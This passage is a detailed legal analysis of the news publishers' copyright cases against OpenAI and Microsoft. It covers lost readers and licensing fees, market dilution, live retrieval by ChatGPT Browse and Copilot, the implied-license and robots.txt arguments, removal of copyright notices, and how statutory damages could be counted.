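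This is OpenAI's strongest argument on lost readers, and it rests on decisions that bind Judge Stein. The publishers' best reply is that readers value more than facts. A film review, a profile or a detailed product comparison contains a writer's judgment and choice of material, and a chatbot that reproduces enough of these could compete with the writer's expression. To win on this point, the publishers need evidence about particular kinds of articles, not just a general theory about "news content".

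Most of the Times articles in the suit are decades old, and OpenAI argues that learning a fact from one of them would not reduce anyone's demand for current news. This argument applies better to training than to live retrieval, which can draw on articles published the same day.

### What AI companies pay for news

The second kind of harm is the loss of fees that OpenAI and Microsoft might have paid. Some AI developers pay for news. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications that signed agreements in 2024, including The Atlantic, Axios and titles owned by Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media, but does not disclose the fees. The amounts in the table come from press reports.

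| Publisher | AI developer | Announced | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Not disclosed |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

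The Amazon deal is the most useful to The Times because it covers the newspaper's own news, recipes and sports site, The Athletic. Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa, and may train its models on the newspaper's articles. Amazon has therefore agreed to pay for a use that OpenAI says should be free.

Amazon reportedly pays a little over 1% of what the Times's journalism costs to produce. The Times's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, so Amazon's payment comes to $40 to $50 for each new work, with the archive included. The payment covers both training and displaying excerpts, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how much is for each.

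To show what their articles were worth to the defendants, the publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). If the index contained the publishers' articles, OpenAI may have paid for access to them while the publishers received nothing. But a search index also contains a great deal of other people's text and Microsoft's own work in organizing it.

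### The circularity objection

A developer needs permission, and so owes a license fee, only if its copying was not fair use. Counting the unpaid fee as harm therefore assumes that the copying was not fair use, which is what the court must decide. It would also make the fourth factor favor the copyright owner in every case, because every copier who does not pay deprives the owner of a possible fee.

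The Second Circuit dealt with this objection in *Texaco*, the 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, by counting lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Journal publishers were already selling photocopying licenses through the Copyright Clearance Center, so their losses counted. The Times sells permissions through the same agency, and it can argue that the deals in the table show a working market for AI licenses.

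Later decisions favored defendants claiming fair use. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the rock band the Grateful Dead. It had paid other owners for their images, but the Second Circuit held that this did not oblige it to pay for a transformative use. OpenAI could make the same argument about its payments to the Associated Press. In *HathiTrust*, the court went further and held that lost license revenue counts as market harm only when the use serves as a substitute for the original.

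The two California judges also refused to count lost licensing fees for training. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz* that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to that market, and Judge Chhabria rejected the claim in *Kadrey* as circular. Judge Bibas took the opposite view in *Ross*, holding that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough. Sag (2025) criticized that ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, but thought its conclusion on the fourth factor might not be entirely unreasonable, because Ross had set out to build a substitute for Westlaw.

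In his 2026 brief, Sag also argues that the news deals do not show that a broader market for training rights exists, because developers may be paying publishers for access to their material or to avoid lawsuits. He adds that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.

The point about access is persuasive because a publisher can supply clean, current text with dates and authors attached, which is worth buying even if scraping is lawful. The argument about scale is weaker against these plaintiffs. A developer cannot negotiate with the owner of every web page, but it can negotiate with The Times, which spent months in 2023 trying to reach an agreement with OpenAI. But a rule that required payment only to owners large enough to negotiate would protect a local blogger less than a national newspaper.

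The claim for lost fees will probably depend on how Judge Stein decides the first factor. If he finds training transformative, *Bill Graham* and *HathiTrust* make the claim hard to sustain. If he finds that OpenAI used the articles for much the same purpose as the publishers, he can follow *Texaco*, and the licensing deals become important evidence.

### Market dilution in *Kadrey*

Judge Chhabria thought the authors in *Kadrey* had overlooked their best argument. He reasoned that a language model can produce almost unlimited competing works in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs. Even if none resembles an author's book, a reader who buys a machine-written romance novel may not buy a human one. He called this indirect substitution and saw no reason to exclude it, since the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the market for the work.

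He expected the effect to be smaller for famous authors, whose readers will not usually accept a substitute, than for unknown writers, who may never get noticed among thousands of machine-written novels. He also suggested that news articles might be more vulnerable than other works, and the publishers now quote that passage to Judge Stein.

Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz* two days earlier. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Judge Chhabria thought the comparison was a poor one because no schoolchild can produce millions of texts.

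Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution is not binding, even in California. Meta won because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution, so the discussion was dicta, meaning it was not necessary to the result. Sag stresses that the judge also wrote it without full briefing from the parties.

### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It acknowledged that the dilution theory was untested but thought the statute covered any effect on the potential market. The Office expected AI systems to increase competition for sales and make it harder for audiences to find an author's work. It gave the example of thousands of machine-written romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used in training.

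In its report, the Office was also more open than the California judges to counting lost license fees as market harm. It said that unlicensed copying should count against a developer where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but not where the barriers to licensing cannot be overcome. Under that approach, a developer might find it harder to defend using newspapers than using anonymous forum posts in the same training run.

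Judge Stein may give the report as much weight as he thinks its reasoning deserves. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the Justice Department rejects the dilution theory and that the news plaintiffs complain the department ignored the Copyright Office.

### A million articles for $6,800

To show how dilution could affect news, the publishers calculated that generating one million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than one cent per article. The Times's figures of $2 billion and half a million works imply an average cost of about $4,000 per work.

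Publishers call the worst of this material "pink slime", meaning low-quality articles, often plagiarized or reworked from real reporting, on sites that pose as local newspapers. In their brief, they say Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. They had already asked the court in September 2025 to make OpenAI disclose how its models help such sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025).

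The calculation proves that a flood of articles would be cheap to produce, but not that readers or advertisers have left newspapers. Articles that nobody opens do not harm the Chicago Tribune. The publishers would need to show, for example, that advertising revenue fell faster in cities where these sites appeared than in similar cities without them. A site can also take advertising from a newspaper without taking its readers, because advertisers often buy space across thousands of websites through automated auctions.

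The publishers also have to connect the flood of pink slime to the copying of their own work. They argue under the first fair use factor that OpenAI's models did not need news articles to generalize. If so, a model trained without those articles might write pink slime almost as well, and the copying would have caused little of the dilution. The publishers could answer that training on news makes a model better at imitating it, but to show this they would need tests comparing models trained with and without their articles.

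Fresh news is another difficulty for the dilution theory. A model can learn from training how a news report sounds, but not what happened at last night's council meeting. A site that covers the meeting must get the facts elsewhere, perhaps from the local paper's report, and copyright allows it to use them. If the site also copies the paper's sentences, the paper has an ordinary infringement claim and does not need a theory of dilution.

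### The objection that nobody owns a genre

Scholars and advocacy groups object to the dilution theory on principle. Copyright gives the author of a detective story rights in that story, but rivals may write their own detective stories, even if they learned how by reading the first. Sag argues that an AI system that helps someone write a different newspaper article creates competition, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, likewise argues that copyright law does not recognize dilution as a harm. Rijo reports that several of the outside briefs supporting OpenAI's view of fair use also attack the theory.

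Sag adds that individual rights are poorly suited to addressing a collective harm. Each article is a tiny part of the training data, and removing any one of them would leave the model's output practically unchanged. It is therefore hard to say that copying a particular article reduced its market, which is the question under the fourth factor. The objection has less force against The Times, which is suing over six million articles, although even those were a small part of a collection drawn from billions of web pages.

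Defenders of dilution can reply that developers, unlike human competitors, copy other people's work onto a server to learn a genre, and that this copying requires a justification. On this view, a competing article may be lawful even if the copying that made it possible is not. *Ross* offers some support, since Ross lost even though its product showed users no headnotes. But Ross competed directly with Westlaw, so the court did not have to decide whether harm to a whole genre counts.

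The Second Circuit has not ruled on dilution. In its Google Books decision, the court asked whether the copying gave the public a competing substitute for the protected parts of the original. A new article with different wording and facts is hard to describe as such a substitute. Judge Stein would have to extend the law to accept the dilution theory, and he would need much better evidence than the plaintiffs offered in *Kadrey*.

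## Fetching articles live to answer questions

### How ChatGPT and Copilot look things up

OpenAI added live retrieval to ChatGPT in early 2023 so that the chatbot could answer questions about events after its training. The company has marketed the feature as Browse with Bing, Browse and ChatGPT Search, and its lawyers call all three Browse.

OpenAI gave the court a real example from September 26, 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. PPC Land sets out the steps that follow such a question:

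1. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context, such as the date.
2. It sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.
3. Bing returns a list of links, each with a short snippet of text from the page.
4. ChatGPT uses the snippets to decide which pages may be relevant.
5. It requests those pages from the websites that published them.
6. It takes facts from the pages and writes an answer with links to its sources.

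The user sees the answer and the links. OpenAI says that Browse uses a limited excerpt from each page to inform the answer but does not display the excerpt. It also says that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in the answer. If ChatGPT opens a newspaper's storm report, it has copied a snippet of the report and then the page itself before the user reads anything.

Microsoft's Copilot also searches before it answers, which Microsoft calls web grounding. The main difference is that Microsoft owns the search engine. Its crawler, bingbot, copies web pages into an index that Bing and Copilot both use. If a user asked about Helene, Copilot could use a storm report that bingbot had already collected. The New York Times alleges that answers built from the index contain much longer excerpts and more detailed summaries than ordinary search results do.

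### Why retrieval is a separate question from training

OpenAI accepts that Browse involves copying separate from training, so a ruling that training is fair use would not settle whether live retrieval is.

Browse can fetch even a report published minutes ago. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Hurricane Helene and learns the landfall time, evacuation zones and expected rainfall may not open the report itself.

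An article also contributes much more to an answer when the system retrieves it than when it is used in training. Most of the answer may come from the retrieved article, whereas a training article is one of billions of texts that each adjust the model slightly.

Both differences bring retrieval closer to a newspaper's own purpose, which counts against OpenAI and Microsoft under *Warhol*. PayAuthors reports that the publishers make this argument about both retrieval and training, which they say deliver news to readers. Retrieval also resembles the TVEyes service more than training does, although ChatGPT usually writes new sentences instead of passing on the original.

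### OpenAI's fair use argument

OpenAI describes Browse as a research tool that extracts facts and reports them in new words. It can tell a user facts that no newspaper owns, such as the New York Philharmonic's appointment of Gustavo Dudamel as music director or the battery life of a new iPhone.

Software cannot find the facts in an article without copying it, so OpenAI relies on cases that allowed copying to reach unprotected material. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a game maker to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), another federal appeals court said that even if facts could not be extracted from a protected work without copying it, copying it for that purpose could be fair use.

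The comparison works better for a landfall time or a battery test result than for a film review, because the critic's judgments are harder to separate from the writing.

OpenAI also says that more than 96% of the alleged Browse copies are only search results, for which Bing sent a snippet and ChatGPT never requested the page. These copies are the easiest to defend, because search engines have shown the public similar extracts for decades. But the percentage doesn't measure how often ChatGPT relies on full articles. If Bing returned 25 results for every question and ChatGPT opened one of them, the other 24 (96%) would be snippets only, yet every answer would draw on a fetched page.

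The two sides also disagree about how much of each fetched article OpenAI used. The publishers say the companies copied whole articles, and Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they warn of a world where technology companies can do so freely. OpenAI says Browse uses only an excerpt. Both may be right, because a website sends the page and Browse then selects the part it needs. The Google Books decision favors OpenAI on this point because users do not see the excerpt.

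OpenAI repeats its argument that losing readers to a summary of facts does not count as market harm. That argument does not cover answers that repeat an article's wording, as in the complaint's example of the subway report.

The publishers also cite custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, including Bypass Paywall, Remove Paywall and NYTimesGPT. Another, Article Reader, offered to summarize a paywalled article if the user supplied its URL. The names suggest that some people wanted a substitute for a subscription, but the publishers would need usage figures to show how many people used the tools that way.

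### The implied license

OpenAI's fallback defense is that it had an implied license, which is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct. OpenAI argues that the publishers permitted the copying by not blocking it.

OpenAI uses a crawler called ChatGPT-User to fetch pages for users, and said that it would obey robots.txt. A publisher could refuse the crawler by adding two lines to that file. The publisher could also set up a "hard block", which makes its server reject requests from the internet addresses OpenAI published for its bots. OpenAI says the publishers knew, or had reason to know, about its bots and did nothing for months.

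| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23, 2023 | OpenAI announces Browse and the ChatGPT-User crawler |
| April 1, 2023 | Times employees discuss the announcement |
| April 2023 | The Times objects to OpenAI and Microsoft about the use of its articles in AI products |
| December 27, 2023 | The Times sues |
| January 2024 | The Intercept blocks OpenAI's crawler |
| Early 2024 | The Times blocks the crawler, nearly a year after the announcement |
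| April 2024 | The Times adds a hard block |

The public version of OpenAI's brief redacts the dates for the other publishers. OpenAI also cites Reuters Institute research finding that 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. This shows that blocking was practical, but that many publishers had not yet done it nine months after the announcement.

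The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system. They argue that a company needs permission to copy an article, and that the owner does not lose its rights by failing to refuse. They add that they did refuse, through their websites' terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

The dates help the Times most, because it complained to both companies within weeks of the announcement. A court could hardly infer consent from a newspaper that was already objecting, even if it was slow to edit its robots.txt file. OpenAI has a better case against the Daily News group, which sued in April 2024 without trying to negotiate first.

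Even if the defense succeeds, it covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the crawler. It is also weaker for the search snippets, which make up most of the alleged copies. Those snippets come from Bing's index, which bingbot builds, so a publisher that blocked ChatGPT-User on the first day could still have appeared in them. Failing to block ChatGPT-User is therefore weak evidence that a publisher agreed to appear in the snippets.

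The publishers also dispute OpenAI's description of its crawling as open and well labeled. They allege that Microsoft built and ran a separate crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told its staff to keep it secret, according to PayAuthors. They also say an OpenAI researcher told co-founder Greg Brockman about "a hack to get around ...". If these allegations concern only the collection of training data, they do not directly rebut the defense for Browse, although a publisher cannot consent to a crawler it does not know about.

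### *Field v. Google* and *Associated Press v. Meltwater*

OpenAI relies mainly on *Field v. Google* (2006), a decision by a federal trial court in Nevada. Blake Field, a writer, sued Google for offering users stored copies of pages from his website. The court held that he had given Google an implied license because he knew how to prevent this with a short instruction in the pages' code and chose not to. OpenAI says that search engines have copied the web for decades on the understanding that sites can opt out this way, and that the news publishers use web scrapers themselves.

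Inferring consent from silence is reasonable for search engines because most website owners want people to find their pages. They have less reason to welcome a chatbot that answers the question itself. In March 2023 there was also no long-standing custom of letting chatbots use news articles, so silence was weaker evidence of consent.

*Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) is closer to the newspapers' suits. Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, copied AP stories from websites and sent excerpts to paying clients. A judge in the Manhattan federal court where Judge Stein sits rejected Meltwater's fair use defense and its argument that websites had licensed the copying by not using robots.txt to keep its crawler out. The decision does not bind Judge Stein, but it concerns news excerpts and nearly the same defense.

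OpenAI says *Meltwater* is different because Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt in that case. The court therefore assumed that the file could only allow or block crawlers for all purposes. OpenAI uses separate crawlers, including GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages for users, so a publisher can allow one use and refuse another.

That difference makes a publisher's choice easier to interpret, but the main objection to the defense is still that every publisher would have to watch for each company's new crawlers and refuse them by name to keep rights it already had. A small local newspaper would find this harder than The Times.

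### The robots.txt ruling

Judge Stein decided a different question about robots.txt in December 2025. Ziff Davis alleged that GPTBot had copied its pages despite instructions in the publisher's robots.txt files not to do so. It sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

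Judge Stein dismissed the claim for two reasons. First, a measure controls access only if visitors must supply information, such as a password, or go through some process to get in. Robots.txt requires neither, so he compared it to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". Second, circumvention requires disabling the measure, for example by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt doesn't disable it.

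Ziff Davis cited a 2007 Pennsylvania decision that treated robots.txt as an access control. Judge Stein pointed out that in that case the file stopped people from viewing old web pages archived in the Wayback Machine. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

The ruling leaves open whether the publishers licensed Browse. Liability under Section 1201 depends on whether a barrier prevents access, while an implied license depends on what the owner communicated. Like a "keep off the grass" sign, a robots.txt file that excludes a crawler cannot stop it, but makes clear that the publisher has not given it permission. OpenAI's defense concerns months when no such exclusion was in place, which Judge Stein did not have to consider. After the ruling, a publisher can still sue for ordinary infringement if a crawler copies an article in defiance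 of robots.txt.

### Microsoft's motion

On September 4, 2026, Microsoft asked for summary judgment on every claim against it in the complaints by The Times and the Daily News group. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes Microsoft's argument that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and had produced "no evidence of market substitution". Microsoft added that the publishers evidently preferred traditional search engines because they had built a business around search results.

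That preference makes sense because search results send readers to newspapers. It also complicates the opt-out argument, because a publisher that blocked bingbot completely would lose its place in Bing's search results as well as in Copilot's answers. To show that publishers had a fair choice, Microsoft needs evidence that they could refuse grounding without disappearing from search results.

Microsoft also relies on Copilot's conversation logs. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company handed over 8.2 million conversations, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. An expert for the publishers found 59,545 that shared at least 16 words with news content used for grounding. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting found another 51 instances of what Microsoft called "substantial overlap"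 with the Center's articles.

The 59,545 conversations are 0.73% of the total. Microsoft considers this low for conversations that were especially likely to contain copying. The rate is roughly 6,000 times the 0.00012% that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, but the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's expert counted verbatim regurgitation in a general sample, while Microsoft's figure comes from selected conversations and includes matches as short as 16 words.

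A sixteen-word match may be only a headline or an official's quotation. But a short match is stronger evidence of copying in retrieval than in a test of memorization, because the system had just given the model the article, so the source of the words is much clearer. Abu-Fadel reports that only 24 responses contained 30 or more words from a book in the authors' suits. The thresholds differ, and the logs were chosen for their mentions of news sites, but the gap is consistent with Copilot repeating text mainly when it has just retrieved it.

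Microsoft says occasional reproduction "hardly undermines" the transformative purpose of training. This is a reasonable defense of training, but it does not address a claim about an article that Copilot retrieved and repeated.

In their own motion, filed the same day, the publishers seek judgment on grounding and output against Microsoft only. They say the same claims against OpenAI are not ready for a decision until the court rules on their sanctions motion, which they filed against OpenAI alone.

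Judge Stein still has to consider Browse, because OpenAI has asked him to rule that it is lawful. If he agrees, those claims end; otherwise, the publishers will still have to prove them in a later motion or at trial. On Copilot, he could rule for either side now, and his reasoning on fair use would probably apply to Browse too. His reasoning on consent might not, because publishers could block ChatGPT-User by name, while Copilot drew on an index that also serves Bing's search results.

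## Removed copyright notices and the possible damages

The main claim left in the news cases, besides infringement, is that OpenAI removed bylines, titles and copyright notices from articles when it turned web pages into training text. Damages for this claim are separate from those for copying and could exceed them.

### What the law forbids

Section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits the removal of copyright management information (CMI). A publisher has to prove four things:

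1. Its articles carried CMI, such as a title, an author's name, a copyright notice, terms of use or a link to any of these.
2. OpenAI removed or altered that information without permission.
3. OpenAI did so intentionally.
4. OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

A website would meet both mental requirements if it cropped a photographer's name off a picture to hide that it never paid for the picture, but neither if its editor accidentally cut off the name while trimming a white border.

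A related provision, section 1202(b)(3), forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed the CMI.

### How web pages became training text

A crawler receives a web page as thousands of lines of code. OpenAI says the title and author may be in hidden fields or in code that tells a browser to display a byline. A model trained on this code would mostly produce code, so OpenAI ran scripts to extract the readable prose from each page. It says the scripts selected text to keep rather than searching for notices to delete, but accepts that they may have left out some copyright management information (CMI).

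The publishers focus on Dragnet and Newspaper, the two programs that extracted text for WebText without the copyright notices. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI used two programs so that one could make up for the other's bugs. It also cites a 2015 blog post that described Dragnet as separating an article from "footers" and "copyright notices". The post suggests that OpenAI's engineers could have known what Dragnet discarded.

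The two accounts are largely compatible. The article's text went into the dataset without the copyright notice and often without the author's name. The parties disagree mainly about why these were left out.

### Raw Story and The Intercept

Judge McMahon dismissed the suit by Raw Story and AlterNet on November 7, 2024, because the two websites lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required that injury to resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognized. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, but the Court allowed only those whose reports it had sent to businesses to sue for damages over this.

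Judge McMahon held that removing copyright management information from articles caused no concrete injury unless someone disseminated the altered copies. She also thought the alleged harm was not close enough to copyright infringement, according to Raw Story Media's *Notice of Motion* (2025).

Judge Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in The Intercept's case, as Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains. In his opinion of February 20, 2025, he treated the right to keep CMI on a work as an addition to the author's property rights. He let The Intercept pursue OpenAI for removing CMI, but he dismissed both of its claims against Microsoft because they lacked specific facts.

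Judge Stein agreed with Judge Rakoff in April 2025. He explained that *TransUnion* relied on a comparison with defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. Copyright infringement has no such requirement, since a person who photocopies a novel has copied it even if no one else sees the copy. This reading is better because the harm in the news cases is much closer to unauthorized copying than to a damaged reputation.

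Raw Story had meanwhile asked Judge McMahon to accept a new complaint, which its lawyers had modeled closely on the one they wrote for the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR). She refused on April 3, 2025. The next day, Judge Stein allowed CIR's claim, which was based on nearly identical allegations.

Raw Story Media asked Judge Stein to reconsider, pointing out that OpenAI had cited the conflict between the two judges as a reason to put all the cases before one judge. Raw Story is not among the news plaintiffs at summary judgment.

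### Why the publishers' results differed

The table shows what happened to each publisher's claim that OpenAI had removed CMI.

| Publisher | Judge and date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Story and AlterNet | McMahon, November 2024 | Dismissed | No concrete injury |
| The Intercept | Rakoff, February 2025 | Went ahead | Injury to a property right |
| The Times | Stein, April 2025 | Dismissed, but could be amended | No explanation of how OpenAI removed the CMI |
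| Daily News group | Stein, April 2025 | Went ahead | Named the two extraction programs |
| CIR | Stein, April 2025 | Went ahead | Described the programs in the most detail |
| Ziff Davis | Stein, December 2025 | Went ahead | Same reasons as in April |

The Times argued that because ChatGPT's answers contained no copyright notices, OpenAI must have removed them before training. Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York was not convinced. The answers contained only excerpts, and a model trained on an article with a notice at the foot could reproduce an excerpt from the middle without the notice.

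OpenAI had named Dragnet and Newspaper in its 2019 paper on GPT-2, so The Times could have described them from the start. Within two weeks of the ruling, The Times asked to add these details, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times seeks leave to file 2d Amended Complaint v. OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *New York Times files second amended US copyright complaint against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2025) reported the new complaint on May 28. The Times's early loss therefore reflects how its lawyers wrote the complaint more than what OpenAI did.

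Judge Stein dismissed the three groups' CMI claims against Microsoft because none of them had alleged that Microsoft removed CMI. They had instead described its investment, its computers and its work on Copilot.

The claims over distributing articles without CMI depended on how much of each article OpenAI had distributed. Judge Stein held that a "copy" must reproduce all or nearly all of the work. The answers in the Times and Daily News complaints were excerpts, and almost all of those in The Times's Exhibit J ended mid-sentence. CIR argued instead that OpenAI and Microsoft had distributed its articles to each other. It relied on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, "we have the data", but he was talking about Microsoft's ability to continue if OpenAI disappeared.

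Ziff Davis had better evidence. It said it found the full text of hundreds of its articles in a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sample's license let anyone copy, distribute or sell the data. Judge Stein allowed the claim in December 2025. He did not consider OpenAI's argument that it was too late to sue over the sample, because OpenAI first raised it in its reply brief. The Times would have had a stronger distribution claim if it had found its own complete articles in the sample.

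### Did OpenAI mean to remove the notices?

At summary judgment, OpenAI argues that knowing a script will drop a byline is different from intending to remove it. It cites section 1202(b), which uses "intentionally" for the removal and "reasonable grounds to know" for the effect on infringement. A 1995 bill would have covered anyone who "knowingly" removed copyright management information, but Congress did not adopt that wording.

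OpenAI's main authority is *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), a Second Circuit decision that binds Judge Stein. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, stripped the hidden data from every image users uploaded. The evidence showed that it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information. The appeals court upheld summary judgment for Shutterstock because the company's reasons had nothing to do with infringement. OpenAI also cites *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms*, in which a California judge ruled in August 2026 that keeping useful information and discarding the rest does not prove intent.

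The publishers argue that the extraction programs were designed to strip copyright management information (CMI), according to PayAuthors. They can also distinguish *McGucken*, because Shutterstock would have worried about viruses even if it had owned every photograph on its site. OpenAI, by contrast, cleaned the articles to make them usable for training, and the publishers say that copying them for training was unlawful. If that copying was infringement, OpenAI's reason for the cleaning is at least related to infringement.

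The publishers' evidence of intent is still weak. A program that separates articles from menus, advertisements and footers has an obvious use unrelated to copyright. The publishers have a better argument about bylines, because Newspaper could have kept the author and title and OpenAI allegedly chose not to. But The Times says OpenAI made that choice because it wanted the text to be consistent with Dragnet's, which is an ordinary engineering reason, much like Shutterstock's. Unless the redacted evidence includes messages in which employees discussed getting rid of notices, OpenAI has the stronger case on intent.

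### Removal that serves a fair use

OpenAI also argues that if training was fair use, its reasons for removing the notices don't matter. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a fair use "is not an infringement", so if the removal only helped OpenAI train its models, it did not facilitate any infringement. Judge Chhabria accepted this reasoning in *Kadrey* in June 2025. He thought Congress could not have meant to excuse a fair user from infringement liability and then make the same person liable for removing "some boilerplate".

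That reasoning is persuasive, but it does not cover every possible infringement. Even if training was fair use, an answer that repeated an article might not be, and the missing notice could have helped to conceal that infringement. Judge Stein held in 2025 that the infringement can be the defendant's own and can already have happened. A ruling for OpenAI on training would therefore remove most of the CMI claim, but not necessarily all of it.

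The publishers argue that a model trained on articles with their copyright notices attached would have repeated the notices along with the text, so users would have seen who owned it. OpenAI replies that the missing notices almost never mattered, because its expert thought the source would have been obvious in all but five of the alleged cases of regurgitation in the logs. In the publishers' own tests, the people writing the prompts already had the articles.

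OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test the theory. They could have trained two small models, one on articles with bylines and notices and one on the same articles without them, and compared the results. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether a model would attach the right notice to a passage or invent one. The chatbots' false attributions to The Times suggest that a model might often invent one.

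Timing is another problem for the publishers. Liability under Section 1202 depends on what OpenAI had reason to know when it removed the CMI, and OpenAI built WebText in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. When Judge Stein allowed the claim to proceed in 2025, he relied partly on later events, including OpenAI's promise to cover the legal costs of users accused of infringement and its changes to ChatGPT to limit regurgitation. Those events are weak evidence of what the engineers expected in 2019.

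The publishers have asked for judgment on only three elements of the CMI claim, according to PPC Land, so they would still have to prove the rest to a jury.

### How statutory damages work

A copyright owner can ask for its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The Copyright Act sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A jury picks the figure within those limits. The award is for each work, however many times the defendant copied it, so training five models on the same article does not multiply the damages by five.

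The owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. To receive statutory damages or legal fees, the owner must normally have registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. This three-month grace period helps newspapers because a chatbot can copy an article minutes after it appears. The Times's daily registrations put it in a much stronger position than a website that started registering after learning about ChatGPT.

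CMI claims do not depend on registration in the same way. This may be why Raw Story and The Intercept originally brought only CMI claims, since the Copyright Office had no bulk registration for frequently updated news websites until July 2024. Statutory damages are $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, and the minimum is more than three times the minimum for infringement. If The Times could prove one violation for each of its 6,030,928 articles, the minimum would be about $15 billion. However, its specific evidence concerns WebText. OpenAI built that dataset from links on Reddit, so it can contain only a fraction of an archive going back to 1928.

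The publishers would qualify for the higher maximum for willful infringement only if they showed that the companies knew they were infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The New York Times relies on the notices on its web pages, its warning to the companies in 2023 and a reported clash that year between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Helen Toner. Toner had written a paper criticizing the company over safety and ethics, including copyright. OpenAI can respond that it honestly believed training was fair use. The two California rulings of 2025 make that belief look reasonable, even if Judge Stein disagrees with them. An allegation that an OpenAI researcher described a way around The Times's paywall is more damaging, because a belief in fair use doesn't explain that as easily.

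### One award for an article or for an issue

The publishers have asked Judge Stein to rule that statutory damages are awarded for each article rather than for each issue of a newspaper. The Copyright Act offers some support for the per-issue reading, because it treats "all the parts of a compilation" as one work for statutory damages, and a daily newspaper is a compilation of articles.

The following illustration uses 6,030,928 Times articles published from 1928 to 2024 and the roughly 35,000 daily issues from those years. It assumes that The Times owns and properly registered every work, that the defendants copied all of them, and that the copying was not fair use.

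| Amount per work | One award per article | One award per issue |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | About $4.5 billion | About $26 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | About $181 billion | About $1.1 billion |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | About $905 billion | About $5.3 billion |

The choice changes the minimum by a factor of about 170. An award of $26 million would be close to what Amazon reportedly pays The Times for one year's license, while $4.5 billion would be three times the *Bartz* settlement. Neither figure is a forecast, because OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' works, and the publishers' experts found only 58% of all the works in OpenAI's training data. If the same share applied to The Times, the minimum counted per article would fall from $4.5 billion to about $2.6 billion.

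The Second Circuit decides how many statutory damages awards a copyright owner can recover by looking at how the owner issued the works. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the owners had released their songs as albums, so they could recover only one award per album, even though the defendants also sold the songs individually. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the court allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also released individually.

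*MP3tunes* helps The Times with its modern articles, because each has its own web page and the newspaper licenses single articles through the Copyright Clearance Center. *Bryant* is more of a problem for older articles, because a reader in 1941, for example, could not buy a single article without the rest of the paper. The Times can respond that people can now read each old article separately in its online archive, but the defendants can argue that the original publication is what counts.

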